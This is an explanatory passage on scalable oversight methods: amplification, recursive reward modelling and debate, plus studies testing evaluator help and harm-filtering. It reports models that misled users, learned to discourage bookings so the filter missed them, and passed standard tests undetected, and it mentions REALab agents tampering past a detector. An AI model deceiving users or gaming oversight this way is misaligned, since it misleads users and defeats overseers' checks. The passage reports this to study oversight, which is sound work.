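*Amplification* gives the overseer copies of the agent as assistants, which could make up for a lack of time and some kinds of missing knowledge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a method for answering questions:

1. A person breaks a difficult question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the agent answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
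3. The agent learns to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person uses the improved agent to help with harder questions.

One test gave the agent a rule that rearranges 64 numbers and asked where a particular number would end up after up to 64 rearrangements. Someone who could not follow all 64 could ask where the number would be after 32, then where it would go from there after another 32. An agent that can follow two rearrangements can help teach itself to follow four, then eight, and so on.

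On this and four other artificial tasks, the agents learned almost as quickly as agents trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computing. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break down questions, while the other agents needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program took the person's place and broke down every question correctly. The results therefore show that the training process can work, but not that people can break down real problems this way or notice when an assistant's answer is misleading.

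Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human who answers questions with access to a model M. In the simpler version of amplification, M learns to imitate Amp(M). In *approval-based amplification*, M learns to give answers that Amp(M) rates highly, much as Arthur does when Hugh consults it about its own proposals. M can then learn answers that the assisted human could recognise as good but would not have thought of. But an answer that only convinces the assisted human is rated as highly as one that is actually good.

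Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses separately trained agents to help with evaluation. Suppose an engineer wants to train an agent to design bridges. She could first train one assistant to check load calculations and another to estimate costs, using human feedback on each task. She would then use both assistants when judging the designs. This works if people can judge the assistants' work more easily than an entire bridge design. If they miss a fault in the assistant that checks loads, the fault will affect every design she approves with its help.

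*Debate* targets misleading answers more directly. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, with each trying to win. If one system submits a cat picture with a hidden message, the other has a reason to reveal it. In amplification, independent copies of the agent answer the easier questions, and none of them has a position to defend. Debate depends on a capable opponent finding it easier to expose a false answer than to discredit a true one. Wen and colleagues' evaluators heard only one side, so we can't infer from their mistakes how well they would have judged a debate.

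### Does the help work?

Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had already tried to help evaluators with debate, written critiques and automatic tests, and by breaking tasks into parts. Most of those studies had not checked whether the help worked against subtle, misleading errors. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues in the same year, states its main finding in its title. The human judges could not read the whole story they were asked about, so the study provides some evidence that debate can help people who lack information.

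Williams and colleagues tested a simpler form of help, in which a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, filtered out training conversations it classified as harmful. They tried four versions, including one that gave GPT-4o-mini written principles, one that had it score harm from 1 to 5, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and combining their advantages did not always help.

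The filter recognised most of the harmful conversations about politics and personal problems, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the filter allowed through. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, which was harder to detect. Agents in REALab had similarly learned to tamper in ways that a detector missed.

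The researchers also tried adding standard safety examples, in some cases up to 75 per cent of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Even without the safety examples, those tests had often failed to detect the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original, because the tests did not include the kinds of user it had learned to mislead.
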